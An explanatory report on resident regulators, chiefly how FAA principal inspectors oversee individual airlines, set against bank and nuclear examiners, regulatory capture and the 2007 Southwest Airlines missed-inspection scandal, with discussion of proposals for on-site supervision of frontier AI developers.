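# Principal inspectors assigned to each airline and proposals for resident regulators at frontier AI developers

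## What is a resident regulator?

A resident regulator is an employee of an oversight agency whose ongoing job is to oversee one company. The United States uses this arrangement in at least three industries. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assigns inspectors to each airline. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a Treasury bureau that charters and supervises national banks, assigns full-time examiners to the largest ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. In 2025 and 2026, researchers, legislators and AI companies proposed something similar for the few firms that build the most capable AI models, and some of those firms gave outside evaluators access.

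Resident regulators are inspectors who watch the same company month after month, and the company must accept their oversight to stay in business. The name is slightly misleading because it suggests an inspector with an office at the company. That describes a nuclear inspector well but an airline inspector hardly at all, since the FAA's teams work from the agency's own field offices.

### Supervision and the alternatives to it

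Scholars of regulation call this kind of work supervision, an idea that originated in banking. Wills's essay for the research organisation GovAI, *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, describes it as a combination of two powers. Supervisors can gather non-public information without opening a formal investigation, by reading internal documents, sitting in on meetings and interviewing employees at any level. They can also choose how to respond to what they learn, whether by offering informal advice, requiring a change in some practice, delaying a product launch or moving to formal enforcement.

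Access and discretion depend on each other. Staff who may ask for any document have to decide which ones to ask for, so wide access brings discretion whether or not a legislature intended it. Without discretion to act, an inspector with full access can observe problems but not correct them. Discretion also helps in bargaining. As Wills points out, companies have a reason to be candid if they expect lighter treatment in return, and a supervisor can raise a problem informally first and escalate only if nothing changes.

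A government worried about a dangerous industry has alternatives to resident regulators, most of them cheaper. One is to approve each product once, before sale, as drug regulators do with new medicines. This works when the danger lies mostly in the product and doesn't change after approval. It isn't enough in aviation, because a well-designed aircraft can still crash if the airline skips maintenance. The FAA therefore has one branch, the Aircraft Certification Service, to handle the engineering standards and manufacture of aircraft, and another, the Flight Standards Service, to oversee airlines' procedures, crew training and maintenance. The FAA's *Flight Standards Service Organizational Handbook* (2026) sets out this division of labour.

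Another option is periodic audit, in which an outsider arrives at a known time and checks the company against a known list. Audits are cheap, fair and easy to explain. They are also easy to prepare for, and the more standard the report, the better a company can get at producing a good one without being any safer. In practice, supervision usually includes audits. According to *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), US law requires a full on-site examination of each large national bank at least once every twelve months. OCC teams meet this requirement through a series of narrower examinations during the year, and they also talk to the bank's management between examinations, which an audit alone would not involve.

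The state can also wait and penalise companies after they cause harm. Fines and lawsuits leave daily decisions to the people who know most about the risks, and they cost the public little until something goes wrong. They deter poorly when the damage would exceed what the company could pay, or when nobody could trace it to one firm. Wills makes a similar point about AI, arguing that society-wide risks, such as help with building weapons, fit poorly into ordinary liability law.

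Supervision also has risks. The discretion that lets a supervisor respond to surprises also permits arbitrary decisions. Companies may not know in advance what compliance requires, an overzealous supervisor can stifle useful products, and an agency that holds many firms' secrets becomes a target for hackers. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills therefore argues that governments should use supervision only where no other approach can achieve the goal, supervision could achieve it, and the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion. People who argue for resident regulators tend to focus on why they are needed, but it is harder to establish whether they can do the job.

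### Three features that "resident" runs together

The term "resident regulator" usually refers to an official who is assigned to one company, continuously receives information from it, and has a desk on its premises. An agency could adopt any of these features without the others.

Assignment makes particular staff responsible for overseeing a particular company. They learn its systems, its internal politics and which manager to call. Both sides also know they will meet again next month, which discourages bluffing. The drawback is that someone who sees only one bank may not notice that five others have taken the same risk. This is why bank regulators also run horizontal examinations, which review one issue across several companies at once.

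How much information a regulator gets from a company can range from occasional applications to daily reports, regular meetings and unscheduled questions. Getting a lot of information does not require assigning staff to each company. For example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that polices US stockbrokers, uses algorithms to screen enormous volumes of trading data. But such screening works only on data in a standard form, and it will miss the odd remark in a meeting that makes an examiner ask to see the file.

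Working on site matters most where the hazard is physical. The NRC's resident inspectors visit control rooms, read the operators' logbooks, and watch tests and repairs as they happen. Plant workers can also find them easily and bring them safety complaints. Bank examiners, by contrast, can see most of what they need on a screen.

The table places four existing arrangements on these scales.

| Arrangement | Assigned to one company? | Flow of information | Desk on the premises? |
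|---|---|---|---|
| FAA airline teams | Yes, though smaller airlines may share an office | Ongoing surveillance, inspections and analysis of data | No; FAA field offices |
| US large-bank examiners (OCC) | Yes, full time at the largest banks | Ongoing monitoring, with examinations through the year | Often |
| UK bank supervisors | Varies with size; small firms handled in large groups | Varies with size; for small firms, a yearly assessment and a closer look when a risk appears | No; visits, usually with notice |
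| Nuclear resident inspectors (NRC) | Yes, but to a plant | Daily observation | Yes |

At the FAA, a certificate management office oversees one large airline or a few smaller ones. An office with several airlines contains smaller units that each concentrate on an assigned carrier. A principal inspector leads oversight of one airline in one specialty, such as flight operations or maintenance. In a vacancy notice for one such post on USAJOBS, the federal recruitment site, the FAA lists responsibility for certification, surveillance, compliance and enforcement at the "assigned air carrier".

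The NRC assigns resident inspectors to a site rather than to a company, since one utility may own many reactors. Its glossary entry, *Resident Inspector*, specifies full-time assignment to a plant, at least two inspectors per site, and an office there. The distinction would matter for anyone applying the model to AI, because an AI developer has no single place where the dangerous process happens. Its researchers, computing centres and senior managers may be in different cities.

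The British row fits the term least closely. The Bank of England, whose Prudential Regulation Authority supervises UK banks, reserves the right to do on-site work at any firm at any time, after giving notice. It has no fixed schedule of visits to smaller firms and assesses them in large peer groups. British supervisors can therefore work at a bank's offices but are not based there, and their assignment to any one small firm is limited.

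American bank supervision is the one case where an agency has changed where its examiners work while keeping the other two features. OCC's *Large Bank Supervision* (2018) explains that large banks have such vast and sometimes global reach that only full-time staff can continuously assess their risks. In 2013 a panel of international reviewers advised the agency to move its teams out of the banks and into shared OCC offices where practicable, partly so that teams would talk to each other more. The reviewers also warned that examiners could go stale and grow too familiar with a bank's middle managers. According to GAO, the OCC began the move but reversed it in 2017, when the Comptroller called it impractical. Examiners kept their assigned banks throughout. OCC's *Large and Global Financial Institutions* describes the agency's presence at institutions with more than $500 billion in assets as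 continuous and on-site.

### What closeness buys and what it costs

The argument for residence starts from information asymmetry, the gap between what a company knows about its own risks and what its overseer can find out. An airline knows which mechanics are behind on their training, and a bank knows which trading desk lost money yesterday. Outsiders learn these things late, and in a form the company chose. A formal right to see documents is of limited help, because a regulator has to know a document exists before asking for it. Regulators who are around all the time can learn things they wouldn't have known to ask about. The NRC relies on its residents for the first assessment of any incident at a plant, and they sometimes inspect outside working hours. Residence never fully closes the gap, because a supervisory team is tiny next to the company and depends on it to collect and sort most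 of what the team reads.

The usual objection to resident regulators is regulatory capture. GAO defines this as when a regulator serves private interests, such as those of the industry it regulates, at the public's expense because of actions by the interested parties. A captured bank examiner might overlook a risky practice or find reasons not to impose a penalty.

Capture can arise from money and careers. In 2017 the banks and thrifts under the OCC made $106 billion in profit and employed 1.3 million people, so an examiner who wanted a better-paid job could readily find one in the industry. The movement of staff between an agency and its industry, known as the "revolving door", can make examiners more lenient long before anyone offers them a job. Capture can also arise from a shared outlook, which GAO calls cultural capture, although GAO's own definition of capture fits this form poorly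 because the company need not do anything. After enough meetings, an examiner starts to see problems the way the bank's managers do, comes to value the relationship, and avoids decisions that would spoil it. Wills counts such excessive deference as a weak form of capture, but it is difficult to detect because the examiner may be entirely sincere.

Working close to a company narrows the regulator's information gap but makes capture more likely. Through daily contact, an inspector learns how a plant really works and also makes friends there. Early in the nuclear programme, Congress asked the NRC whether a single resident could have the technical breadth to oversee a whole power plant, and whether frequent contact with the plant's staff would compromise the resident's objectivity. On breadth, the agency replied that the resident was a generalist, "the principal inspector for the site", who could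 call on specialists from the regional office.

Agencies have needed rules to keep resident regulators objective. The NRC discourages its residents from joining social activities that involve plant employees and reassigns them after at most seven years. The OCC reassigns the examiner in charge of a large bank after five. Rotation also loses knowledge, because an inspector who leaves after seven years takes away what they learned about the plant, and the successor starts with a wider information gap. An agency can choose how closely its inspectors work with a company, but they can't gain that knowledge without being exposed to the company's influence.

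However, taking inspectors out of the building may widen one route to capture even as it removes another. GAO lists information asymmetry as a threat to a regulator's independence. Staff who depend on a company for specialised knowledge may be unable to be sceptical of what it tells them. A regulator who stays away and cannot check the company's claims is also easily influenced. Whether removing inspectors reduces the risk of capture overall probably depends on how much they knew to begin with.

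### Why people make the comparison with AI

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as examples. An early policy paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), applied the word "frontier" to highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, and stressed that such abilities can appear unexpectedly. There are three reasons for comparing these developers with airlines, banks and reactors. First, there are few of them, and a government can afford only a limited number of dedicated teams. Second, AI changes quickly, so detailed rules go out of date, while people on the spot can adjust what they ask about. Third, a developer decides how to train a model, how to guard it and how to use it internally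 before the public sees any product, so a regulator who waits for the release misses many of the important choices. Wills argues that supervisors could learn of new capabilities before a company announces them and could watch how it uses its own AI tools. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, likewise want the law to apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses, much as Flight Standards oversees the airline and leaves aircraft engineering to its sister service. The comparison is weakest on measurement. Bank examiners can start from capital ratios and from rating scales that US agencies share, but there is no agreed measure of how safe an AI model is, so a resident at an AI company would have to rely much more on personal judgement.

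## How does the FAA oversee a single airline?

The FAA assigns each airline a team of inspectors, who approve its training and maintenance programmes, visit its hangars, watch its crews at work and decide how to respond when someone breaks a rule. The airline often needs their permission, such as to add a new type of aircraft or lengthen the gap between maintenance checks, so they have some leverage over it even when it has done nothing wrong. But there are few inspectors, and they get much of their information from the airline itself.

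### The team and its principal inspectors

The Office of Air Carrier Safety Assurance, one of four offices in the FAA's Flight Standards Service, oversees airlines. According to the FAA's current organisation order, in force since February 2026, the office has six divisions, which divide up the airlines by workload, technical specialty and region. The divisions run the certificate management offices (CMOs), and the CMO staff who oversee an airline are its certificate management team. Another Flight Standards office, for general aviation, oversees most small charter operators and independent repair shops.

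The same order makes the team responsible for certifying and inspecting the airline, looking for risks in its data, enforcing policy, investigating incidents, giving technical guidance and helping with training. Some of these jobs conflict. Inspectors who advise an airline on how to read a rule may later have to decide whether the airline broke it, and it is hard for them to be strict about a procedure they helped shape.

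The three principal inspectors, for operations, maintenance and avionics, spend much of their time reading documents that the airline wants to use and deciding whether to allow them. They can do this by approval, an explicit decision that the airline must have before using the document, or by acceptance, which lets the airline use a document it has submitted unless the inspector objects.

The principal operations inspector oversees flying. This inspector approves crew training programmes and the minimum equipment list, which sets out which equipment can be out of order when an aircraft takes off. The airline's general operations manual needs only acceptance, not approval. Operations inspectors watch flights and simulator tests, and the principal can refuse an incomplete training course or a new kind of operation that crews aren't ready for.

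The principal maintenance inspector covers airframes and engines, approves the programme of maintenance checks, accepts the maintenance manual, and sends inspectors to look at aircraft, hangars, records and outside repair contractors. An airline that wants to do a costly check less often needs this inspector's approval. The principal avionics inspector has the same powers over instruments, radios, wiring and navigation equipment, and can hold up permission to land in very poor visibility if the airline doesn't maintain the necessary equipment well enough.

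Some of this work requires judgment because there is no precise standard to check against. JSfirm's *The Assistant Principal Operations Inspector (APOI)*, a vacancy notice for the operations principal's deputy, lists making sure at all times that an airline has adequate staff, organisation and equipment. No regulation can fix in advance how many people are enough for every airline. The deputy's duties also include chairing joint meetings with the industry and dealing with the airline's top managers.

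### What the FAA can grant, refuse and take away

To fly passengers, a company needs an air carrier certificate and operations specifications, which list its individual permissions. The federal certification rules in the eCFR's *Part 119* forbid anyone to operate as an airline without both documents or in violation of them. They also forbid advertising flights without authorisation. A company must apply at least 90 days before it plans to start operating, and it must run proving tests under the same rules that will apply once it is certified.

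The operations specifications matter more from day to day. They set out which kinds of flying the airline may do, with which classes of aircraft, and under what limits and procedures. An airline may not operate in a geographical area unless its specifications authorise it to. Legally, most of the document is separate from the certificate, so the FAA can change one permission without reconsidering whether the company should be an airline. An airline can petition for reconsideration if it objects to a change or is refused one it wanted. Under the FAA's organisation order, the head of the Flight Standards Service has the final say within the agency and may delegate that authority.

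The FAA can hurt an airline without a formal penalty by withholding a permission. In 2024 United Airlines had a run of mishaps, including wheels falling off aircraft and a body panel coming off a Boeing 737 in flight. The FAA opened a review that April and at first barred United from starting routes to new cities, according to Paddle Your Own Kanoo's *FAA Slammed in New Report That Found it Relied Upon ‘Virtual’ Inspections* (2026). The review ended in October without finding significant safety issues. The ban held back United's growth without affecting its existing flights, which makes this kind of restriction useful. Suspending United's certificate would strand huge numbers of passengers, and the airline's managers presumably know how reluctant the FAA would be to do that.

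FAA inspectors may also inspect an airline at any time and place, and those with the proper credentials may ride in the cockpit to watch the crew. They don't need to suspect a violation first.

When inspectors find a violation, their mildest response is a compliance action, in which the airline agrees to correct the problem and pays nothing. An administrative action is a formal letter, usually a warning. Legal enforcement means a fine, called a civil penalty, or the suspension or revocation of the airline's certificate. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan* describes a Compliance Program that assumes most companies follow the rules willingly. Inspectors should therefore use whatever response will fix a problem most effectively and keep strong enforcement for intentional violations, which the agency regards as the greatest safety risk.

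The FAA allows this leniency because inspectors need airlines to admit their mistakes, and airlines will admit fewer if each admission brings a fine. But the approach only works if somebody notices when an agreed correction has failed and the same violation comes back.

### Choosing what to inspect

A large airline has far more flights, aircraft and repairs than its FAA inspectors can check. Since 2016, inspectors have chosen what to check using the Safety Assurance System (SAS), a set of policies and procedures with supporting software. SAS is the agency's own tool, and the FAA's *Safety Assurance System (SAS)* page stresses that it imposes no extra requirements on the companies.

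SAS replaced the Air Transportation Oversight System, which the FAA used for airlines, but kept its central idea of examining how an airline designs its procedures and then how those procedures work. An archived FAA guide for companies seeking a certificate says that, in the second stage under the older system, inspectors used a questionnaire to find out whether employees followed the design and whether it produced the intended results. SAS extended this approach across Flight Standards and into other safety offices, so inspectors of airlines and of mechanic schools now follow the same steps in the same software.

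The work begins with a profile of the airline. SAS stores basic facts such as the contents of the operations specifications, and the airline submits changes through an external portal. The principal inspectors assess where the risks lie using the Certificate Holder Assessment Tool (FAA, *SAS Acronyms and Definitions*, 2022). Rapid growth, a new type of aircraft or high turnover among managers might raise the assessed risk.

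The principals use the profile to draw up a surveillance plan. SAS divides a company into systems, such as organisational management, and then into subsystems and smaller elements. Each system has a level of criticality, which determines how often inspectors must look at it, at least. For mechanic schools, the intervals are 6 months for high criticality, 12 for medium and 24 for low, according to slides that FAA (2023) officials presented to the schools. Principals can add inspections if they are worried about something or remember an earlier finding.

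The next step is to assign inspectors. A 2018 FAA description of the software gives the example of a local office that lacks the staff for an assessment and borrows an inspector from a neighbouring office. If nobody is available, agency policy is to postpone the inspection and record the lack of resources as the reason.

Inspectors then collect data by answering standard questions about the design and performance of the company's systems. The FAA's *N 8900.532* (2019), a notice to inspectors, distinguishes design assessments, which test whether a system meets the standard for approval or acceptance, from performance assessments, which test whether it works as intended and keeps the risk acceptable. To assess the design of a system for scheduling maintenance checks, for example, an inspector would read the manual to see who tracks the due dates and what happens if that person is away. To assess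 its performance, the inspector would pull the records of some aircraft and see whether mechanics did the checks on time. The questions come from regulations, FAA guidance, and a list of seven qualities that any good procedure should have, such as a responsible owner and a way of measuring results. The software removes questions that don't apply to the company.

Finally, the principals analyse the answers. They may be satisfied, order a closer look or require the airline to correct something. What they learn goes into the next plan.

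One weakness of the process is that a question can go unanswered without prompting any action. Inspectors can mark a question "not observable", for instance if it concerns de-icing and they visit in summer. According to the 2023 slides, this is one of only two kinds of answer that let an inspector take no action. The other is that the company met the standard.

In February 2026 the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, its internal watchdog, published an audit of how the FAA oversees maintenance at United Airlines. Paddle Your Own Kanoo reports that the FAA's certificate management office for United did about 40% of its planned on-site inspections of maintenance facilities virtually in 2024. The auditors read 33 reports of virtual inspections, and in nearly half of them inspectors had marked at least 50% of the questions "not observable". Broderick's *Audit Flags Nagging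 FAA Maintenance Oversight Issues* notes that the auditors called this use of the answer improper. FAA officials defended the virtual inspections as a way to continue surveillance when they were short of staff.

A partial inspection is probably better than none, provided the record shows how partial it was. But Behm (2026), who was then running the inspector general's office, warned Congress in *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities* that the models the FAA uses to set inspection priorities don't account for the uncertainty that virtual inspections add. An area that inspectors have barely seen could therefore look safe and be given lower priority.

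### The airline's own safety system

Federal rules require each airline to have its own safety management system (SMS), which is separate from the FAA's SAS. The SMS is the airline's formal method for finding hazards, judging how serious they are, deciding what to do about them and checking that the remedy worked. If mechanics keep installing a part the wrong way round, the airline should catch the pattern through its SMS before an FAA inspector does.

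Safety management systems (SMS) help the FAA cope with its shortage of inspectors. In JDA Aviation Technology Solutions' *DOT IG points out that 2 FAA MX inspectors not keeping up*, the consultant Sandy Murdock argues that officials turned to SMS because they knew Congress would never pay for inspectors in proportion to the industry. By his figures, US airlines have grown from about 3,000 aircraft and 300,000 employees in 1978, when Congress deregulated fares and routes, to about 7,000 aircraft and 800,000 employees now. An inspector who can read an airline's own safety data can look for trends and save site visits for places where something seems wrong. Murdock's firm sells advice on SMS, so he has an interest in promoting it, but the growth he describes is hard to dispute.

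Under a safety management system (SMS), however, inspectors have to judge the quality of the airline's reasoning about risk, which is harder than checking whether a mechanic signed a form. In a 2020 audit concerning Southwest Airlines, DOT OIG found that inspectors weren't evaluating the airline's risk assessments because the FAA had given them no guidance on how to do it. Auditors who looked at United six years later found that inspectors were still struggling to use SMS data properly, according to Broderick.

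### An overdue maintenance check

Suppose an inspector from the CMO visits a hangar to assess how well an airline follows its maintenance schedule. She compares the records of ten aircraft with the intervals in the approved programme. One aircraft was due for a landing gear examination after 3,000 flights but has made 3,060 without it.

The airline's maintenance managers have to make the first decision, and quickly. They should take the aircraft out of service until mechanics have done the check, because flying it before then would mean knowingly breaking the rules. If they refused, the inspector would call the principal maintenance inspector, who could go to the airline's senior managers and, if that failed, ask the FAA's lawyers for an emergency order.

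The inspector then records her finding in SAS. It requires follow-up, so she opens an entry in the system's action tracking tool. She and the principal use a decision chart in the FAA's guidance to choose between compliance action and enforcement. The choice depends on whether somebody missed the check on purpose and whether the airline is willing and able to fix the problem. If a planner had altered the flight count to keep the aircraft in service, the case would go towards enforcement. The team would gather the evidence, but the agency's lawyers would handle any fine or suspension.

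In this case the violation looks like an unintentional mistake, so the principal inspector sends the airline a compliance action letter that describes the violation and asks for the cause and a remedy. The airline's managers find that on the day the aircraft arrived from another carrier, a clerk typed in the wrong number of past flights. They correct the number and offer to retrain the clerk.

The principal can reject that as too narrow, because other aircraft arrived in the same batch and nobody else checked the clerk's entries. The airline then reviews the records for the whole batch and adds a second person to verify each new entry. If that changes a procedure that needs FAA approval, the principal must also approve the new version. Some months later an inspector samples the records again and finds no overdue checks, so the principal closes the item. The finding stays in the airline's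 history, and inspectors can cite it as a reason to check the subject again sooner.

The airline might also have found the missed check first and reported it under the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program. The FAA has changed its policy so that it no longer has to take even administrative action when it accepts a disclosure, but the airline would still have to fix the problem.

Real cases can take much longer. In an audit of the office that oversees SkyWest, a large regional airline, DOT OIG found that the FAA had gone more than four years without resolving problems in how the airline remotely cleared aircraft to return to service after maintenance. The office's leaders had also told inspectors to seek corrections by a method that is not in FAA guidance. Among other things, the auditors recommended that inspectors not send general correspondence in place of a compliance action letter. Behm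 told Congress that such departures from guidance can leave an airline confused about how serious a risk is.

The SkyWest auditors also found that inspectors didn't always recognise repeated violations. In the landing-gear example, inspectors would treat each overdue check as a new clerical error and close it properly, while the airline's scheduling stayed as bad as before. An inspector who had followed the airline for years should notice the pattern, but only if someone reads the old findings.

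### How many inspectors there are

At the end of the 2025 fiscal year, the FAA had 980 non-supervisory inspectors working on air carriers, and it expected to have 1,021 a year later. They are a minority of the agency's inspectors; many others oversee small operators, individual pilots and aircraft factories. AVweb's *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers* gives the total as 4,086 and reports a plan to reach 4,888 by fiscal year 2035. In fiscal year 2025, however, the agency hired 338 inspectors and lost 424.

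Replacing inspectors is slow because the job requires substantial aviation experience. Employees join the FAA's safety branch at an average age of 46, and new inspectors and engineers then receive one to fifteen weeks of initial training. The agency offers some recruits $25,000 to take posts in places where it has trouble hiring.

The FAA estimates how many inspectors it needs by multiplying the average time per task by the number of tasks it expects. Both figures start from past work, so an office that has skipped inspections for years can appear to need fewer inspectors than it does. The agency tries to estimate how staff shortages change the amount of work people do, and managers adjust the results, but the baseline is still the work that inspectors completed.

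National staffing totals can hide shortages at a single office. In July 2025 a third of the authorised posts at the FAA's United office were vacant. Auditors also found that the FAA had one maintenance manager, one avionics manager and two assistants to oversee United's 521 Boeing 737s, according to AirlineGeeks' *Watchdog Faults FAA’s Oversight of United’s Maintenance Practices*. This met the agency's staffing rules, but the auditors judged it too few for the required surveillance and recommended new rules that take account of fleet size. The ratio was worse for engines. United's engine operation handles more than 2,000, and Broderick reports that the FAA had two inspectors on that work, one of whom was due to retire in 2026.

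As a result, the CMO missed inspections. United relies on 22 outside repair companies for essential maintenance, and the CMO should have inspected them all each year. It missed 8 in fiscal year 2023 and 13 in 2024. Inspectors were putting accidents, incidents and investigations first, routine surveillance second, and certification work last, if they had time for it. That order is sensible on any given day, but over a year it means the team mostly reacts to things that have already gone wrong and the airline waits longer for its permissions.

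FAA officials agreed with most of the recommendations and promised to act on them by the end of 2026. According to Fortune (2026), they also promised to build up inspector capacity more systematically. United said it works closely with the FAA every day and has its own safety management system.

Turnover disrupts oversight even where posts are filled. Behm told Congress that when managers changed at the SkyWest office, the FAA had no formal process for handing over communications with the airline or unfinished compliance actions. The office lost knowledge, and corrections came late.

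### Where inspectors sit and what they need to be told

Some FAA field offices are near the airline they oversee, and others are far away. The office for Southwest, a Dallas airline, is in neighbouring Irving, according to AVweb's *FAA Admits Lax Oversight Of Southwest Airlines*. SkyWest is based in St. George, in the far southwest of Utah, but its inspectors' office is in Salt Lake City, in the north. In March 2024 the FAA's *SkyWest CMO* page said they worked under a "virtual oversight concept".

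Inspectors can examine an aircraft themselves, but they need the airline's records to see how often a fault has recurred across the fleet or why managers decided it could wait. They also need the airline to keep its SAS profile up to date and disclose its own violations. Finally, they need airline employees to report mistakes, which many do through a separate scheme, the Aviation Safety Action Program.

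Airlines don't always hand over information readily. Delays in getting SkyWest's data were one reason its violations took so long to resolve, and DOT OIG recommended a clear procedure for inspectors to escalate such delays. Inspectors assigned to United told the auditors that the airline gave them no remote access to its SMS records. It would show them extracts in a video meeting, where they could take notes but not screenshots. They could also visit a United building and read the records while airline staff watched, but they couldn't take copies away.

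AirlineGeeks gives the airlines' reason for this caution. Once the FAA holds a document, the public can request it under the Freedom of Information Act, and the law doesn't protect SMS records as a class. An airline that writes frankly about its own hazards therefore risks having them reported in the press. Companies can mark the data as confidential, and inspectors are entitled to request and review it under certain conditions. Some inspectors apparently didn't know this, and the auditors recommended that the FAA explain the protections to all its inspectors.

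## What has gone wrong between airlines and their assigned inspectors?

Oversight of an airline can fail because inspectors don't know about a danger, or because they know and do nothing. When they don't know, the cause is usually missed inspections, poor data or too few staff. When they know and don't act, one possible cause is regulatory capture. Both kinds of failure happened at Southwest Airlines in 2007, and Congress, the Transportation Department's inspector general and an independent panel all examined the case.

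### The missed crack inspections

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and a flight attendant died. The FAA later ordered airlines to check older 737s for fuselage cracks every 4,500 flights once an aircraft had made 35,000 flights. Such an order, called an airworthiness directive, has the force of law. An aircraft that misses a required check may not fly until mechanics have done it.

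On 14 March 2007, Southwest discovered that it had missed this check on dozens of aircraft. *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA’s Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs* (Scovel, 2008) put the final count at 46 aircraft, which had made 61,224 flights while overdue. Some of the aircraft had flown overdue for as long as nine months. Scovel was the inspector general at the time, and his office estimated that the overdue flights carried 6 million passengers.

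Southwest told its principal maintenance inspector, Douglas Gawadzinski, on 15 March that it had aircraft overdue for inspection. FAA rules required him to make sure the aircraft stopped flying. He let them keep flying and encouraged Southwest to use the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, which would spare it a fine only if the violation stopped at once. Southwest filed its report on 19 March, stating that the violation had stopped, which Gawadzinski knew was untrue. The overdue aircraft made 1,451 flights after the airline first discovered the problem, and several of the aircraft passed through airports where mechanics could have inspected them. When mechanics did inspect the aircraft, they found cracks in five of them, including a crack four inches long.

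As a lasting remedy, Southwest offered to counsel its staff and add one employee to the group that tracked directives. Gawadzinski accepted this and closed the case within weeks. His office didn't obtain the aircraft's registration numbers until November, so it couldn't check before then whether the airline had reported every plane. In February and March 2008, Southwest reported five more violations of airworthiness directives. Two involved the same crack inspections, and the airline found one of those only because Scovel's office had asked it to recheck its figures.

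### What the principal inspector knew

Gawadzinski later admitted to FAA investigators that he had knowingly let the aircraft fly and had been wrong to do so. He said he had feared that grounding them would have "negative consequences for the FAA". Scovel didn't accuse him of taking money or seeking a job at the airline. If that was his real reason, Gawadzinski had come to see a grounding as a problem for the agency as well as the airline, which looks more like cultural capture than corruption.

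Gawadzinski was also judging disclosures from a man who had recently worked for him. In September 2006 an FAA inspector who had overseen Southwest's maintenance and reported to Gawadzinski became the airline's regulatory compliance manager, two weeks after leaving the FAA. The former inspector managed Southwest's compliance with directives and its self-disclosures, and represented the airline in its dealings with the FAA.

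Regional managers had received warnings since 2005. That December the head of the Southwest office asked for a review, which found five cases in which Gawadzinski had sent the airline a mild letter when he should have started enforcement. The office head also complained that Gawadzinski had let Southwest change its maintenance programme for at least two years without FAA approval. Scovel found no evidence that the region acted on either matter. In 2006 the region sent a team to look into the tension between the two men, and the team recommended team-building exercises.

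But the FAA could have found the missed checks long before the airline reported them and the office failed to act. FAA inspectors were supposed to examine Southwest's system for complying with directives every five years, and they had last done so in 1999. They also hadn't carried out 20 other key maintenance inspections in at least five years, and FAA headquarters didn't know.

### The inspectors who reported it

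Bobby Boutris, an inspector who worked under Gawadzinski, had been raising concerns about Southwest's tracking of directives since 2003. His account of what followed, given at a hearing in April 2008, appears in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Critical Lapses in Federal Aviation Administration Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008). In January 2007 Gawadzinski assigned him to examine how the airline managed directives. Two Southwest managers asked for a different inspector, but the head of the FAA office kept Boutris on the job. Boutris told the airline that he would also look at aircraft records, and he was due to start on 15 March, the day Southwest reported the missed checks. He believes the airline searched its records because it knew he was about to. If so, Southwest found and reported the violation because it expected an inspector who knew where to look.

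A week later, during a night inspection at Chicago's Midway airport, Boutris saw a mechanic repairing a crack in a fuselage. He learned that the aircraft had been carrying passengers while overdue for inspection and that his supervisor had known, and he reported this to the head of the office. Gawadzinski then passed on an anonymous complaint against Boutris, which he said had come through a Southwest representative. The FAA took Boutris off oversight for five months while it investigated, and never substantiated the complaint. It moved Gawadzinski to another FAA office.

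Douglas Peters, another inspector, led the office's own investigation of the disclosure. He testified that when he raised his colleagues' conduct with the new acting manager, the manager picked up a family photograph and warned him not to jeopardise his career and that of his wife, who also worked for the FAA. In July 2007 Peters went to the House committee's staff. The following month he and Boutris took their evidence to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that handles whistleblowers' disclosures. The FAA began enforcement against the airline only in November, and in March 2008 it proposed a fine of $10.2 million (Senate Commerce Committee, *Aviation Safety Oversight Hearing*, 2008).

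At the House hearing, committee chairman James Oberstar called the case the most egregious safety lapse he had seen in 23 years. He also objected to the FAA calling airlines its customers. The agency had started a Customer Service Initiative in 2003, and Boutris said airlines used its feedback line to praise the inspectors who went along with them.

FAA executives told the committee that the problem was confined to one office. Boutris and Peters said that regional managers had known about it and done nothing. The record supports them, since internal reviewers told the region in April 2007 that Gawadzinski had condoned the flights.

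It is harder to tell how many other offices had similar problems. Scovel described one other case in detail, from a mechanics' strike at Northwest Airlines in 2005. An FAA inspector had warned that replacement mechanics lacked training. The airline complained about him, and FAA managers confined him to office duties. The agency told him that his concerns had no merit, although its own second review had confirmed some of them. In both cases, an inspector was removed after an airline complained.

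The FAA was soon accused of being too strict instead. After the Southwest case became public, it ordered a check of compliance with its directives at every airline, and inspectors found wiring on American Airlines' MD-80 aircraft that didn't match a directive. Within a week of the House hearing, American grounded all its MD-80s and cancelled 3,100 flights. Most airline officials who spoke to the independent panel thought the FAA had interpreted the directive unusually strictly. American's inspectors denied that the hearing had influenced them. An airline in this position can't easily tell whether its inspectors have become stricter because they changed their view of the risk or because they are afraid of Congress.

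### The dispute over rotation

DOT OIG's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines and Use of Regulatory Partnership* (2008) made eight recommendations, and the FAA fully accepted six. The FAA agreed that an office manager must sign each self-disclosure, so that no inspector could accept and close one alone. It also promised to alert regional managers to overdue inspections. It only partly accepted a proposal for an independent office to investigate safety issues its employees raised, and offered a new internal reporting system instead.

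The FAA also agreed to a two-year cooling-off period. During that time, a former inspector who joined an airline he or she had inspected could not represent it before the agency. This ban is now in the federal rules for airlines. It would have kept Gawadzinski's former subordinate out of the liaison job, though Southwest could still have hired him and asked his advice on how to deal with the FAA.

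Scovel's office recommended that supervisory inspectors change posts periodically to stay objective, but the FAA refused. The agency replied that repeatedly moving inspectors and their families was impractical and that the cost would be exorbitant. It estimated that rotating staff every three years would cost $12 million a year for principal inspectors alone, $27 million with managers included, and $129.3 million for all flight inspectors, a broader group than the recommendation covered.

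Rotation wouldn't always require a family to move, either. The FAA's offices for Southwest and American are both in the Dallas area, and Peters transferred from one to the other in October 2007. The objection is stronger where an airline's office is far from any other. DOT OIG acknowledged these difficulties and suggested alternatives, such as checking offices for overly close relationships and reassigning only the inspectors concerned.

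The independent panel appointed by the Transportation Secretary also opposed compulsory rotation. Its report, *Managing Risks in Civil Aviation* (Stimpson, Babbitt and colleagues, 2008), accepted that long relationships increase the risk of capture but considered detailed knowledge of one airline worth keeping. It proposed that experienced managers from other regions review any office whose management team had stayed together for more than three years. The FAA could then move people if the review gave it a reason.

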